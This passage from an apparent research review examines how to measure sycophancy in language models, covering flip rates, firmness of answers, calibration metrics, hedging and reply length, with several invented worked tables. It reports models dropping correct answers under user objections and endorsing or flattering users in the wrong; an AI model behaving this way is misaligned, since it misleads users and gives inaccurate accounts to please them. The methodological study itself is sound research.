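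*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found a similar side effect of SFT. Models fine-tuned on data meant to reduce sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of users' valid corrections.

Models change some answers when asked again, even if the user doesn't object. Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation with the user's objection deleted but the request to answer again kept. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed up to 26% of its answers. An ordinary flip rate would include these changes, so researchers should subtract them when measuring sycophancy.

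The replies can also show why an answer changed. Under most of the polite objections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the arithmetic in 70% to 91% of its replies, up from 15% without an objection, and usually ended with the right answer. Haiku often switched answers without showing any calculation. When the user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

The test's wording also needs care, because it can change the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure? Two Confounds in a Sycophancy Benchmark* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examines SycEval, the benchmark Yang and colleagues used to measure dropped answers. The original SycEval study found that models give way more often when an objection comes before their answer than after it. But the early objections always named an answer, and the milder late ones did not. When both named one, models gave way more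 often to the late objection in three of five comparisons. Naming an answer increased how often models followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points.

The position of the answer-format instruction can affect how often a model capitulates. Moving it from the objection to the question raised capitulation by 19 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 8 in Qwen3-4B. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues also sampled 20 answers per question. A model that capitulates in a fifth of its answers may appear never to capitulate if researchers check only its most probable answer.

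### Flip rates and firmness

Measurements by Yao and colleagues showed that flip rates also mix how much a model defers to the user with how firmly it held its original answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two checkpoints answer the same 1,000 questions correctly, and researchers sort the answers by how far each led the wrong answer the user suggests.

| | Loosely held answers | Share dropped | Firmly held answers | Share dropped | Total dropped |
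|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 600 | 40% | 400 | 5% | 26% |
| After training | 200 | 60% | 800 | 10% | 20% |

The overall flip rate falls from 26% to 20% because a larger share of the trained model's answers are firm, even though it flips more often at both levels of firmness. This comparison requires the same firmness cutoff for both checkpoints. Yao and colleagues divided each checkpoint's answers into fifths, which suits comparisons within a checkpoint, but one checkpoint's firmest fifth may be much firmer than another's.

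In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) studied 56 open models, separating how strongly each initially preferred the correct answer from how far pressure shifted that preference. To compare two models, they used only questions where both favored the correct answer under a neutral prompt. Instruction tuning made models more robust mainly by strengthening their initial preference for the correct answer. A more confident model tends to move further in log-odds under the same pressure, which could be mistaken for greater deference, so they repeated the analysis with each shift divided by the spread of that model's initial preferences.

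### Calibration at equal accuracy

Better accuracy can lower both ECE and the Brier score even when confidence rises. In another invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions before and after training, stating either 90% or 60% confidence each time. Training raises its accuracy from 60% to 70%, but it gets 550 questions right both times and 250 wrong both times. Comparing its confidence on those 800 questions holds accuracy constant.

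| Questions | Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Before | 60% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| | After | 70% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Same outcome (800) | Before | 69% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| | After | 69% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

ECE and the Brier score improve across all 1,000 questions but get worse on the 800 that the model got right both times or wrong both times. Of the 250 questions it got wrong both times, its stated confidence was 90% on 60 before training and on 150 afterward. AUROC falls in both comparisons because high confidence has become a weaker sign that an answer is right.

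Researchers should report results for both sets of questions. The larger set shows how well the finished model's confidence matches its accuracy, and it includes the questions on which training changed the outcome, where users benefit from the improvement. The smaller set leaves those questions out and shows whether the model has become more confident without becoming more accurate.

The calibration questions should not include a suggestion from the user. *PARROT* (2025) describes work by Sicilia and colleagues (2024) in which mirroring the user sometimes improved apparent calibration. If the prompt includes the user's opinion, a sycophantic model could therefore seem better calibrated than an independent one.

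### Hedges and length

Useful hedges appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so researchers have to check hedges against correctness instead of just counting them. In this invented example, three models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 700 right and 300 wrong. A plain answer is one without a hedge.

| | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged | Share of plain answers that are wrong |
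|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 140 | 150 | 21% |
| Model X | 420 | 210 | 24% |
| Model Y | 35 | 120 | 21% |

Model X hedges more than twice as often as the starting model, but its unhedged answers are less reliable because it hedges right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. Model Y hedges about half as often as the starting model, and its unhedged answers are as reliable as before. When Y hedges, it is wrong 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the starting model. But Y also gives 180 wrong answers without hedging, up from 150. Which model is better depends on how much harm an unhedged wrong answer does compared with a hedged right one.

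Length complicates all these measurements. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users whom other members had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the post, replies that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. Rewarding short answers to such posts could therefore favor endorsement. For other requests, replies that endorse the user may be longer, since flattery can add words.

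Researchers can compare answers of similar length to the same prompt. But if training removes "I am not sure, but" from an answer, the answer also gets shorter, so comparing only answers of equal length can hide part of the change. Reporting results both with and without matching for length avoids this problem. The GRPO runs showed that adding a length penalty during training does not avoid it.

Answer length can also distort AUROC, because some automatic graders favor answers of a certain length and some confidence measures vary with length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) proves that a bias shared by the grader and the confidence measure skews AUROC rankings. For example, if a grader accepts short answers too readily and the model assigns them higher probabilities, the model's confidence will seem to predict correctness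 better than it does. Of the seven grading methods tested in the paper, AI judges were the least biased by length. An AI judge may still mark down hedged answers, so researchers should remove the hedges before the judge grades them.
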